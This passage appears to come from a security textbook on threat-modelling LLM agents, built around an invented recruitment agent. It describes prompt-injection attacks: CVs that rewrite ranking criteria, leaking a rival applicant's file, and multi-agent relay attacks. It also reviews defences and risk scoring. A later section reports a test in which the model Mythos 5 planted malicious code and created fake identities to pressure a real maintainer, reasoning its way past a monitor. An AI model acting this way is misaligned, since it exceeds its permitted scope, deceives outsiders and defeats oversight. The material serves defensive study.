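The first part is true if the agent reached $T$ through a sequence of tools that appeared in the recorded runs. The second part is true if the input and circumstances fit at least one learned pattern $R_{T,k}$ for $T$.

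AgentGuardian learned its rules from 60 normal runs each of a research assistant and an IT support agent. In testing, it caught 18 of 20 bad runs and wrongly blocked 8 of 80 normal ones. About half of the blocked runs had unusually long inputs or took unusually long to process. The others followed a sequence not seen in the learning runs.

Another six normal runs failed because the model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools, and AgentGuardian flagged these too. Catching such mistakes is useful even without an attacker. With a smaller model, the number of failures rose to 37.

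AgentGuardian's result of 18 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the published examples of bad inputs are unrealistic. One is an email address with two @ signs, though a real attacker would use a working address. Another is a request for research from the year 2028. Some of the IT examples were more realistic, such as a complaint about a slow computer that also asked the agent to run a system command. Both of AgentGuardian's misses were in the IT test.

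The main drawbacks are that it blocked 10% of normal runs and needed 60 clean runs for each agent. Patterns learned from only ten runs accepted almost any input. Abaev and colleagues don't report how much the checks slow an agent down.

Someone should also read the learned rules. One example in the paper is supposed to restrict a file-reading tool to text files in two folders, but a third alternative in its pattern accepts any text file in the working folder or its subfolders, as long as the path contains no spaces.

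AgentGuardian would probably not stop the recruitment agent from emailing a rival's file. During the learning phase, it would record the agent reading the database and then emailing applicants at many different addresses, because that is how the agent sends invitations. The formula checks each call's input against patterns for that tool, but it never compares an email's recipient with the person whose file the agent has just opened.

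### ToolGuardian: checking tools and combinations

Ravindran and Deochake's system, ToolGuardian, vets each tool before an agent may use it, then checks individual calls during a task. Vetting uses up to four kinds of evidence: the tool's description, the requests it makes to the operating system, its behaviour in a trial run with fake services, and its source code. ToolGuardian turns the evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool accesses the network", and applies written rules to them.

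The researchers tested ToolGuardian's vetting on eight harmless tools and eight hostile ones. The hostile tools were altered versions of real tools that kept their original descriptions. Using descriptions alone, ToolGuardian rejected five of the hostile tools and five of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

Adding the operating system requests and the trial run gave the best balance. ToolGuardian then rejected six of the eight hostile tools and none of the eight harmless ones. It allowed the other two hostile tools and all the harmless ones, but only with restrictions. Adding the source code raised the number of rejected hostile tools to seven, but it also led ToolGuardian to reject two harmless ones. Powerful tools for system administrators can look much like malware, because both run commands and connect to networks.

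To test the checks made during a task, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with a chain of calls. ToolGuardian judged all 20 correctly, as did two other versions of the system, one using conventional code and one using a language model to interpret the rules. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its rules.

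Without the rules about combinations, the conventional version still classified all 12 single calls correctly but let four harmful chains through. This supports checking pairs of permissions, as the recruitment company did with its table, although four chains in a small test are weak evidence of how often such chains occur in practice.

The language model version used about 2,700 tokens of input and 600 of output for each decision during a task, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls would use a lot of tokens. The version with formal rules took hardly any computing time, but people had to write the rules and think of the exceptions. The recruitment company would need a fairly detailed rule, because "private data, then email" describes both the theft and a normal invitation. The facts that the rule checks would have to include whose data the agent had read.

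### Why approval prompts fail

Asking a person to approve risky actions is a common final safeguard, and Meta's rule relies on it when an agent needs all three properties. Microsoft (2026) lists attacks that bypass human approval among the older problems that agents make materially worse.

Sometimes approvers can't see what they are approving. In both of Invariant Labs' demonstrations, the agent asked for permission, but the approval window hid the harmful part of the request. Training users to take more care wouldn't have helped much with the hidden keys, because even the expanded view didn't show them. An approval window couldn't have shown the hidden copies from postmark-mcp, because the tool added the recipient after the request.

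The other problem with approval requests is fatigue. Suppose the recruitment agent makes six tool calls for each of 200 applicants and asks for approval of every call. A recruiter would get 1,200 requests for a single vacancy, nearly all of them harmless, and would soon start clicking "approve" without reading. Meta warns about users who blindly confirm a warning. Software companies are also moving away from constant prompts. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several plans. In this mode, the software handles many permission decisions itself.

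OpenAI recommends showing approvers the proposed effect, the data or system involved and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. A recruiter who is asked "Send details from Applicant B's file to Applicant A?" is more likely to notice the problem than one who is asked "Allow the agent to use email?" Ordinary software should generate the question from the tool call, because a hijacked model could describe the email as a routine invitation.

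Approval also comes too late to prevent some harm. Once the agent has read the rival's file, the details stay in its context even if the recruiter refuses the email, and it could still put them in a calendar invitation or a web address. The company would do better to block access to other applicants' files during scoring, let template invitations go out without approval, and ask a recruiter to approve only unusual emails. Requests to send one applicant's details to another should then be rare enough for the recruiter to read them properly.

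## Finding threats to planning

Limits on tools control which calls the recruitment agent can make. In a planning-stage compromise, the attacker leaves those limits alone and changes the agent's goal or its choice of steps, so that permitted actions serve the attacker. For example, the agent could select the wrong person for an interview while opening only the files and editing only the scores it is allowed to.

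### How a plan forms

Some agents write a to-do list before they start, while others choose one step at a time, but either way the plan can change at any point. Suppose a recruiter asks the recruitment agent to rank forty applicants for a laboratory job. These inputs shape what it does:

| Input | What it normally adds | How it can redirect the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The recruiter's request and the job requirements | A vague request leaves the agent to choose its own criteria |
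| Context | CVs, emails and web pages | A stranger's text looks like a new requirement |
| Memory | The hiring manager's known preferences | A false note adds a step or a criterion |
| Tool results | Scores, free interview slots, error messages | A false result makes a bad step look sensible |
| Messages from other agents | Requests and finished subtasks | Another agent passes on a stranger's instruction |

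The inputs also affect each other. Baek and colleagues describe how hostile text can alter a decision, the decision can change an outside system, and the agent can later read that change as a fact. For example, if the recruitment agent records a wrong score in a database, it can later read that score and treat it as correct.

### A CV that changes the ranking goal

One applicant for the laboratory job has a lot of experience with an unusual instrument that the job doesn't require. The applicant adds a paragraph to the CV that looks like an update to the job requirements and makes experience with this instrument the most important criterion. The agent opens this CV twelfth and treats the paragraph as coming from the employer. It rechecks the first eleven CVs for experience with the instrument, applies the same test to the rest, and ranks the applicant first.

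This attack doesn't need persistent memory, and its effect on the agent ends with the session unless the agent saves the new criterion. It can still do more damage than a CV that only raises its own score. A recruiter may notice a weak CV with a high score. Here, the applicant does have the experience and the rivals lack it, so a recruiter who checks a few CVs against the agent's reasons will find that they match. To detect the attack, the recruiter would have to compare those reasons with the original job requirements.

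### Goal changes, drift, false results and loops

The changed ranking is an abrupt change of goal, because one piece of text caused it and the agent's behaviour changed after step twelve. If the company logs the agent's criteria at every step, an investigator can probably find the CV responsible.

Drift happens gradually, as the agent adds sub-goals. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking agent whose user wants a recipe and the ingredients for it. The recipe recommends a particular brand of pan, so the agent adds a skillet to the shopping cart. The agent has to add some sub-goals the user never mentioned, such as checking what is in the pantry, but the user didn't agree to buy cookware.

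Siu and colleagues distinguish drift from injection on the grounds that no outside source ordered the change. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because the recipe did recommend the pan, and a recipe writer who sells pans would benefit from the result. The recruitment agent could drift similarly. It checks applicants' former employers to rank the applicants, searches for the applicants' names to check the employers, and ends up reading their personal social media pages. Each search helps with the one before it, but the recruiter asked for none of them.

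A false tool result can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. Suppose an agent is comparing rival job candidates, and a web page gives the wrong founding date for one candidate's former employer. The candidate appears to have worked there before the company existed, so the agent reasonably concludes that the CV is dishonest. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss the false date.

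In Siu and colleagues' version, a shopping agent places a correct order, but a compromised tool sends the goods to the attacker and returns a false confirmation. They consider this detectable because the agent's run no longer serves the user's goal. But a checker that relies on the same false confirmation would count the order as successful. Detecting the problem requires a second source, such as the shop's own records or, for the founding date, a company register.

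An agent can waste resources by getting stuck in a loop. It might keep reloading a web page that never finishes loading, or go back and forth between two tools that give conflicting results. Siu and colleagues leave resource exhaustion out of their framework because ordinary system-level measures largely deal with it. This is mostly right, since a cap on steps, time or cost will end any loop. But if the recruitment agent reaches the cap after scoring 25 of the 40 applicants, the other 15 could miss out on an interview. The software should mark such a ranking as incomplete and keep the agent from sending invitations.

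### When an action has left the task

Siu and colleagues define departure from a task with three functions. The function $H_p$ takes the user's prompt $p$ and returns its objective, $o_0 = H_p(p)$. The other two give yes-or-no judgements, with 1 for yes:

$$H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0) \in \{0,1\} \qquad H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) \in \{0,1\}$$

$H_{Tr}$ indicates whether the record of the run so far, $Tr_{t-1}$, serves the objective, and $H_a$ indicates whether the next action, $a_t$, does. The action is off task when $H_a = 0$, and the run as a whole has drifted when $H_{Tr} = 0$. An action can be off task even when the run has not drifted. For example, if a cooking agent switches on a microphone to overhear which ingredients people mention, the run is still about recipes, but a request for recipes doesn't authorise the recording.

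In the changed ranking, $a_t$ is the step in which the agent saves a low score for a rival who has never used the instrument. If $o_0$ is "rank the applicants by the published requirements", then $H_a = 0$, because the instrument isn't one of the requirements. If $o_0$ is only "rank the applicants", a checker could reasonably return 1. The framework's condition on sources wouldn't catch the attack in the second case, because it allows an instruction from a stranger whenever the resulting action serves the task. Whether the attack counts as a violation can therefore depend on how precisely the recruiter worded the request, so the company should record the criteria before the agent opens any CV.

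No software can compute these functions exactly. Real systems approximate them, often by asking a language model whether an action fits the goal. Siu and colleagues warn that the model's judgments may be inconsistent or manipulated by hostile text.

### Why plans are hard to check

As with pairs of tools, steps that are harmless one by one can do damage together, so a reviewer who judged each step separately would miss some harmful plans, even if every judgement were correct. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a shared project and later makes the whole project readable by everyone. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls such sequences "unsafe action chains". To catch one, a reviewer has to track how each step changes the system, including who can read which file.

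The same input can also lead to different plans, because the model samples its actions. A single passed test therefore proves very little about an agent, though repeated tests can estimate how often something happens, so Schneider exaggerates in concluding that "unit tests prove nothing". Suppose a hostile CV changes the ranking in 5% of runs. Ten tests would all miss it about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and a team would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Normal variation also makes manual review harder. If the agent checks CVs in a different order every time, one odd extra check is easy to overlook.

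### When one agent instructs another

Schneider's customer-service case has four agents. A triage agent talks to customers and routes their requests, and a knowledge agent looks up documents and earlier tickets. A transaction agent changes accounts and moves money. A supervisor agent handles approvals and keeps the audit log. Anyone can write to the triage agent, which can reach the transaction agent through normal messages.

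The attack goes as follows:

1. A customer submits a support ticket with hidden instructions. They could be in the message, in an attachment's metadata or in the customer's stored preferences.
2. The triage agent follows them and adds malicious content to the request, for example a false statement that the company owes this customer a refund.
3. The request goes through the knowledge agent, which adds background material, so it now looks well researched.
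4. The transaction agent changes the account, because it treats the agents that send it requests as authoritative.
5. The supervisor logs the change as legitimate, since every agent followed the rules for messages.

No single agent does anything unusual. In Schneider's attack tree, the attacker needs the triage agent to accept the text and forward it, the transaction agent to act on it, and the supervisor to let it through. The company therefore needs to reliably block only one of these steps. It can't count on the triage agent, because that agent must read whatever customers write. Human approval at the supervisor's stage may fail if tired staff approve everything.

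The transaction agent is the best place to block the attack. Schneider recommends preventing agents with high exposure to outsiders from instructing agents with high privileges. Taken literally, this would also stop genuine refunds, which have to start with a customer. A workable version would let the triage agent pass on only an account number, an order number and a type of request. Ordinary software would check the order and the refund rules before the transaction agent could pay anything.

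This case is a constructed scenario, and research on real systems of this kind is fairly thin. Baek and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed focused more on single agents than on complex groups of agents or long tasks. Siu and colleagues' framework doesn't specify how a user's authority passes from one agent to another. Chu warns that one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions through a whole network of agents that trust each other.

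The recruitment agent would have the same problem as the triage agent if its calendar supplier replaced the booking tool with an agent. It would then be reading strangers' CVs and sending requests to an agent that controls interviewers' diaries. A hostile CV could make the recruitment agent ask the calendar agent to clear an interviewer's whole day, and this would look like an ordinary request from a known customer.

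### Fixing the plan before reading the CVs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a design that keeps untrusted text away from the planning. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works. For the recruitment agent, the ranking would proceed like this:

1. A planning model receives the recruiter's request and the job requirements, but no CVs. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens each CV, extracts the relevant experience, calculates a score and saves it.
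2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from a CV, a separate reading model extracts it. Hostile text may fool the reading model, but that model can't send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores each extracted fact with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the call, the data in it and the tags, and then allows or denies the call.

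The separation of the two models comes from an earlier proposal by Willison. By itself, it protects the order of the steps but not the data that passes through them. A hostile CV couldn't add an email to the plan, but if the plan already included one, the CV could influence its address or contents. If the tags show that a fact comes from one applicant's file and that only that applicant and the recruiters may read it, the policy can keep it out of an email to anyone else. The company needs this link between file and recipient to protect a rival's file.

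CaMeL would also prevent the change in ranking. The planning model never receives the fake job requirement, and the reading model can only return the facts specified in the program. Those facts don't include anything about the instrument, so the paragraph can't affect how the agent evaluates the other 39 applicants.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design treats the language model as a black box, which suits a company that rents its model and can't retrain it. It also criticises the use of Python because some of its features make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where data can flow. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. Such rules could forbid sending invitations before a recruiter has approved the ranking, and require that every applicant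 eventually gets a score.

#### Protection and lost usefulness

Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, for some simpler defences. A filter that restricted which tools the agent could use cut the attack success rate by 88%, and a detector for injected text cut it by 86%. Marking outside text with delimiters or repeating the user's request cut it by 28% at most. However, the detector also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 69% to 41.5%. These figures are older, and attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed more often.

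The tool filter's result is encouraging for designs that restrict the agent in advance, but it doesn't measure CaMeL, which restricts the agent much more. Fixing the plan early is also a problem for tasks that depend on what the agent reads. If the recruiter asks the agent to deal with replies to invitations, the right next step depends on each reply. The planning model can prepare for common cases, such as an applicant who wants a different day, but a request for a sign language interpreter may need a step that the program doesn't contain. The software could pass such replies to a recruiter, or let the planning model read them and lose the protection of a fixed plan.

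#### False data in a correct plan

A fixed plan can still produce a bad result if it uses false data. An applicant could falsely claim ten years of experience, or hide text in the CV that makes the reading model report ten years instead of two. The tags would correctly show that the number came from the applicant's CV, and the policy would allow the agent to use it because an applicant's CV is supposed to affect that applicant's score.

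CaMeL therefore limits the damage to one inflated score instead of forty rankings, but it can't check whether the score is deserved. The company could make the reading model quote the passage behind each fact and have ordinary software check that the passage is in the CV. This would expose some of the reading model's errors but not an applicant's lies, so a recruiter would still have to check the leading candidates' claims with their former employers.

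Fixing the plan in advance also works only if everything the planning model reads is trustworthy. If developers let it read the agent's notes, a false note from an earlier session could change the criteria before the program is written.

### Harm without an attacker

The cooking agent that buys a skillet can drift without an attacker. Siu and colleagues consider it a more serious failure when an agent pursues its own goal, such as avoiding shutdown, because it is then acting on instructions that no authorised person gave. An agent can also pursue the goal it was given by means that nobody approved. This happened in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software project during a test.

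The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

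Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people. The institute thinks it did so to complete a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could only succeed by going outside the intended scope. The mistake isn't a full explanation, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. A tester who picked one of the 43 runs at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

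#### What the replays found

The institute published its own analysis the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the incident with simulated tools. The researchers took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

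Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the bad arguments they found always supported continuing. They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

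The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. The low rates for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because those models more often suspected that their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended) was being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones.

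#### Whether misconduct belongs in the threat model

There are reasonable arguments for leaving this kind of conduct out of a threat model. Security teams usually plan for people who want to cause harm. Alignment is mainly the job of the model's developer, and a company that rents a model can't retrain it. The test conditions were also unusual, and the institute has found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

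Other evidence suggests that severe cases are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' work. The search found four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe. All four happened in hacking tests where the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. The records didn't include the institute's tests. They came mostly from research and training, and many were from agents without internet access, so the search is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would misbehave.

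The company has more reason to include the agent's misconduct because it controls what the agent can reach, even if it can't change the model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The same should apply to an agent at work. Limits on network access protect outsiders from a misbehaving agent as well as from a hijacked one, and the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code in either case. A threat model that lists only the company's attackers could easily omit people the company's own agent might harm.

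The entry should describe what the agent could do and to whom. It doesn't need to explain the model's motives, which even researchers with full access to its reasoning found hard to establish. The replays also suggest that the company shouldn't rely on written prohibitions alone. It can't rely on a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning either. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

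In a realistic case for the recruitment agent, a recruiter tells it to get a reference for every shortlisted candidate by Friday, and one referee doesn't reply. The agent can email any address, so it might send ten reminders in the hiring manager's name or invent a reason why the request is urgent. The company could limit the number of emails to each referee and require a fixed template. It should also let the agent finish the task by reporting that it couldn't get the reference, so that it doesn't have to deceive the referee to finish.

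## Ranking threats and choosing controls

The recruitment company's team has found more threats than it can deal with before the agent goes live. It has to decide which to fix first, which controls are worth adding, and who takes responsibility for the remaining risk.

### Likelihood, severity, reach and reversibility

Likelihood is the chance that an attack succeeds within some period, such as a year. Severity is how bad the result is for each person affected, and reach is how many people or systems it affects. Reversibility is whether the company can undo the harm. It can correct a wrong score before the interviews, but it can't take back an email containing somebody's home address.

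*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades attacks on agents in a similar way, by the worst action the agent took. The grade depends on the privilege the action used, whether it went beyond its proper scope, and whether it was reversible. At the top of the scale, an agent sends private content to an outsider and then deletes the record of sending it. On the AgentDojo tasks, one defence let through an action that crossed scopes even though its attack success rate was zero.

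The simplest way to rank threats is a matrix. The team rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A result of 6 or 9 is high, 3 or 4 is medium, and 1 or 2 is low. The team then moves a threat up one rank if the harm spreads widely and is hard to undo. With invented ratings, five of the recruitment agent's threats look like this:

| Threat | Likelihood × severity | Reach and reversibility | Rank |
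|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile CV gets a rival's file sent to an applicant | 2 × 3 = 6 | Any applicant; permanent | High |
| A false note changes later rankings | 2 × 2 = 4 | Every later vacancy; hard to trace | High (moved up) |
| A CV changes the ranking criteria | 2 × 2 = 4 | One vacancy; reversible until the interviews | Medium |
| The calendar supplier misuses interview data | 1 × 2 = 2 | Every interviewee; permanent | Medium (moved up) |
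| The agent pesters a referee | 2 × 1 = 2 | One person; an apology usually suffices | Low |

This takes about an hour, and a hiring manager with no security training can follow it and object to a rating. But the ratings are vague. Two people can both choose "2" for likelihood when one is rating the chance per CV and the other the chance over a whole year. The matrix also doesn't show how much a particular control would help.

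### CVSS

Security teams often rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produced the two different scores for EchoLeak. The analyst records, among other things, whether an attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account, and how much harm they could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. As *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains, version 4.0 converts these answers into a six-digit code and takes the score for that code from a table of 270 scores. It then lowers the score if the flaw is milder than the worst case with the same code.

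The result is a number from 0 to 10, but NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The published number is usually a Base score. According to CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, Base scores describe the worst case without reference to any particular system. The guide strongly recommends adding Threat and Environmental metrics, which adjust the score for actual attacks and for the organisation's situation. NVD doesn't supply these, so the recruitment company would have to work them out.

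CVSS is better suited to a flaw in an identifiable piece of software, such as the link filter in EchoLeak, than to an agent that misuses tools which work correctly. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. Skills that exposed data had a mean CVSS score of only 1.84, though a language model acting as judge rated them suspicious. This gap fits the way CVSS works, since it has no metric for how easily untrusted text can redirect an agent. However, the judge could be wrong, so CVSS may not have underrated every one of these skills.

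### AIVSS

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version on 19 March 2026. It uses two formulas:

$$U = (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T$$

$$\text{AIVSS} = (C + U) \times M$$

$C$ is the CVSS score, and $10 - C$ is the most it could increase. $F$ is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so $F/10$ is the fraction of that increase the agent's abilities could add. $T$ is 1.00 if attackers already use the exploit, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the threat is only theoretical. $U$ is the resulting uplift. $M$ is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

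OWASP assigns a demonstration almost as high a value as a real attack because many exploits against agents are plain text, so an attacker can often copy a demonstration without building anything.

#### Scoring the leak

Suppose a hostile CV could make the agent send a rival's file to an applicant, but a recruiter now has to approve anything the agent sends outside the company. For $C$, the team can borrow 7.4 from OWASP's worked example of an impersonation attack, because its CVSS entries fit reasonably well. The attacker needs network access but no account, the attack is hard to carry out, and the recruiter has to take an active part by approving the email. The example also assumes serious harm to integrity, which fits if the same hostile text could overwrite scores. A team that scored the leak alone would get a lower $C$.

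| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | The agent changes live scores without approval |
| Tools | 1 | It can open every file and email any address |
| Natural language | 1 | Text drives its choice of tools |
| Context | 1 | It acts on CVs, web pages, notes and diaries |
| Unpredictability | 1 | Its choices vary, with few limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show its actions but only some of its reasons |
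| Persistence | 1 | It keeps notes across sessions |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same service account |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own instructions or tools |

The factors add up to 6.5. Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks, so $T$ is 0.97. Nobody has tested how well the recruiter's approval works, so the team uses OWASP's default of 1.00 for $M$:

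$$U = 2.6 \times 0.65 \times 0.97 \approx 1.64$$

$$\text{AIVSS} = (7.4 + 1.64) \times 1.00 \approx 9.0$$

A score of 9.0 is just high enough to be critical. If a colleague scored the agent's use of context at 0.5, the total would be 8.9, which is only high. OWASP advises treating scores within one severity band as equal and acting on differences that cross a boundary. Here, crossing the boundary depends on half a point that reasonable people could dispute, so the team shouldn't give much weight to the critical rating.

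OWASP is also unclear about how to score safeguards. It says to assume weak mitigation unless the assessor can demonstrate that the controls work, but its definition of "partial" includes controls that nobody has validated. Under that definition, the recruiter's approval would count as partial mitigation and reduce the score to 7.5.

A threat register should record which version of the scoring system produced each score. Version 0.5, from 2025, averaged the CVSS score and the factor total, and Aviv and colleagues were still using it in August 2026. With the same inputs, it would give the leak a medium score of $(7.4 + 6.5)/2 \times 0.97 \approx 6.7$. Averaging could lower a flaw's score because the flaw was in an agent. Version 0.8 fixes this by adding to the CVSS score instead, so that only the later adjustment for safeguards can lower it.

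Version 0.8 of OWASP's scoring system doesn't separate serious threats very well. Of OWASP's ten scored examples, seven are rated critical and three high. The system is more useful for showing where a risk comes from. In one example, the score for gradual manipulation of an assistant's goal rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP says a large rise like this calls for limits on the agent, such as less autonomy or fewer tools, because fixing the technical flaw alone would barely help.

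AIVSS can't compare two controls of the same strength either, since both get the same value of $M$. Even the best safeguards reduce a score by only a third. OWASP calls that limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

### Calculating with an attack tree

A team can use an attack tree to compare controls directly if it gives each step a probability. The tree below is based on the earlier one for the leak. It adds the recruiter's approval and merges two steps, the agent obeying the text and the agent opening the rival's file, into one. All the numbers are invented.

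**Goal: an applicant receives a rival's file.** All four steps must succeed:

1. The agent reads hostile text (0.9), through any of these:
   - a CV (0.75)
   - a former employer's web page (0.5)
   - a reply to an invitation (0.2)
2. The model obeys, opens the rival's file and tries to send the details (0.1).
3. The recruiter misses the problem at approval (0.3).
4. At least one way out is open: email, a calendar invitation or a web address (1.0).

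Two rules are enough for the arithmetic, provided the events are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chance of another. If all the steps must succeed, multiply their probabilities. If any one of several alternatives is enough, multiply the chances that each one fails and subtract the result from 1:

$$P(\text{all}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

$$P(\text{any}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

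The 0.9 in step 1 comes from the rule for alternatives: $1 - 0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is then $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 1.0 = 0.027$, or 2.7%.

Attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 2.7% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak over 50 independent attempts is $1 - 0.973^{50}$, or about 75%.

Suppose the company considers two more controls. One is a filter that stops 85% of hostile texts. The other is a destination list that enforces the earlier rule about who may receive each file, and it closes 95% of the exits.

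| Controls | Chance per attempt | Chance over 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 2.7% | About 75% |
| Approval and filter | 0.405% | About 18% |
| Approval and filter, after the attacker adapts | 2.16% | About 66% |
| Approval and destination list | 0.135% | About 6.5% |
| Approval, destination list and the weakened filter | 0.108% | About 5.3% |

In the third row, the attacker has learned to write texts that the filter usually misses. The filter now stops only 20% of them, so it provides almost no benefit. The list doesn't depend on how the attacker words the CV, so new wording alone won't get around it.

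Schneider recommends switching one control off and recalculating the whole tree. In his example, removing a list of allowed network destinations makes data theft eight times as likely. He also suggests looking for the control that closes the most attack paths for the least effort. For the recruitment agent, a rule that links files to recipients covers both email and calendar invitations, whatever text started the attack, but the web reader needs a separate restriction.

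A control that makes a necessary step impossible is better still, because it reduces the product to zero. One example is blocking access to other applicants' details during scoring.

### How the numbers can mislead

The 75% figure depends on the attempts being independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose the model always obeys one hostile text in ten and never the other nine. An attacker who picks one text and sends it 50 times has only about a 10% chance of getting any file, but if the text works, it will probably produce 13 or 14 leaks. The average is still about 1.35 leaks per 50 attempts, but the leaks are concentrated in about one attack in ten. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 75%.

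Controls can also fail together. A CV that gets past the filter because it looks ordinary may also look ordinary to the recruiter. If the recruiter misses 80% of the attempts that get through the filter, instead of 30%, the chance of a leak over 50 attempts rises from 18% to about 42%.

The 95% for the destination list is suspect for a different reason: it is the share of exits blocked, and an attacker doesn't choose exits at random. If the attacker finds the one exit in twenty that stays open, the list gives no protection and the figure returns to 75%. In EchoLeak, the data left through a Teams service that the security policy allowed. However, the company can list every exit and check them one by one, which it can't do with every possible wording of a hostile CV.

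Even measured probabilities may not fit the deployment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition to attack agents. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its visible answer hid this from the user. If nobody reads the recruitment agent's closing message, an attack on it doesn't need to hide anything, so the competition's success rate could be too low for this agent, even with the same model.

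### Words or numbers

These problems are good reasons to rank threats in words. No company has reliable data on how often applicants attack recruitment agents, and a figure such as 6.5% looks like a measurement even when someone invented every input. People can question a "high" rating more easily than a decimal. OWASP's AIVSS team is also working on a qualitative method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which uses decision trees to turn severity bands into decisions about what to fix. The team intends companies to use it alongside AIVSS.

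Another option is to keep the tree but score each branch by its CVSS exploitability instead of inventing probabilities. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) does this for a system that makes clinical recommendations, and the prompt injection branch scores 7.5. The paper links direct and indirect prompt injection to published vulnerabilities, so other people can check the ratings. But exploitability describes how easy an attack is, not how often it will happen. The scores also use CVSS 3.1, which OWASP doesn't accept as an input to AIVSS.

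Verbal ratings can also obscure how risk adds up over repeated attempts. Most people would call a 2.7% chance of a leak per attempt low, and a team that wrote "low" in its matrix might never notice that 50 attempts make a leak more likely than not.

The tree's comparison of controls is also more reliable than its percentages. With approval alone, the chance of a leak over 50 attempts would be about 13% if the model's chance of obeying were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and about 98% if it were 0.3. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast. But the destination list beats the filter in every case, because it lets through 5% of the attempts that reach it, the filter lets through 15%, and the other probabilities are the same for both. The team would prefer the filter only if it thought the list let through more than 15%.

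The recruitment company should therefore rank its threats in words and use a tree only for the one or two that justify the effort. It should tell managers that the list matters more than the filter, and roughly by how much, but it should not promise them a 6.5% risk.

### The threat register

A threat register records what the company decided about each threat. OWASP suggests putting AIVSS scores and the reasons for them into the company's existing risk register, where managers already compare other business risks. An invented register for the recruitment agent might look like this:

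| Threat and rank | Owner | Control | Evidence | Remaining risk, and who accepts it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
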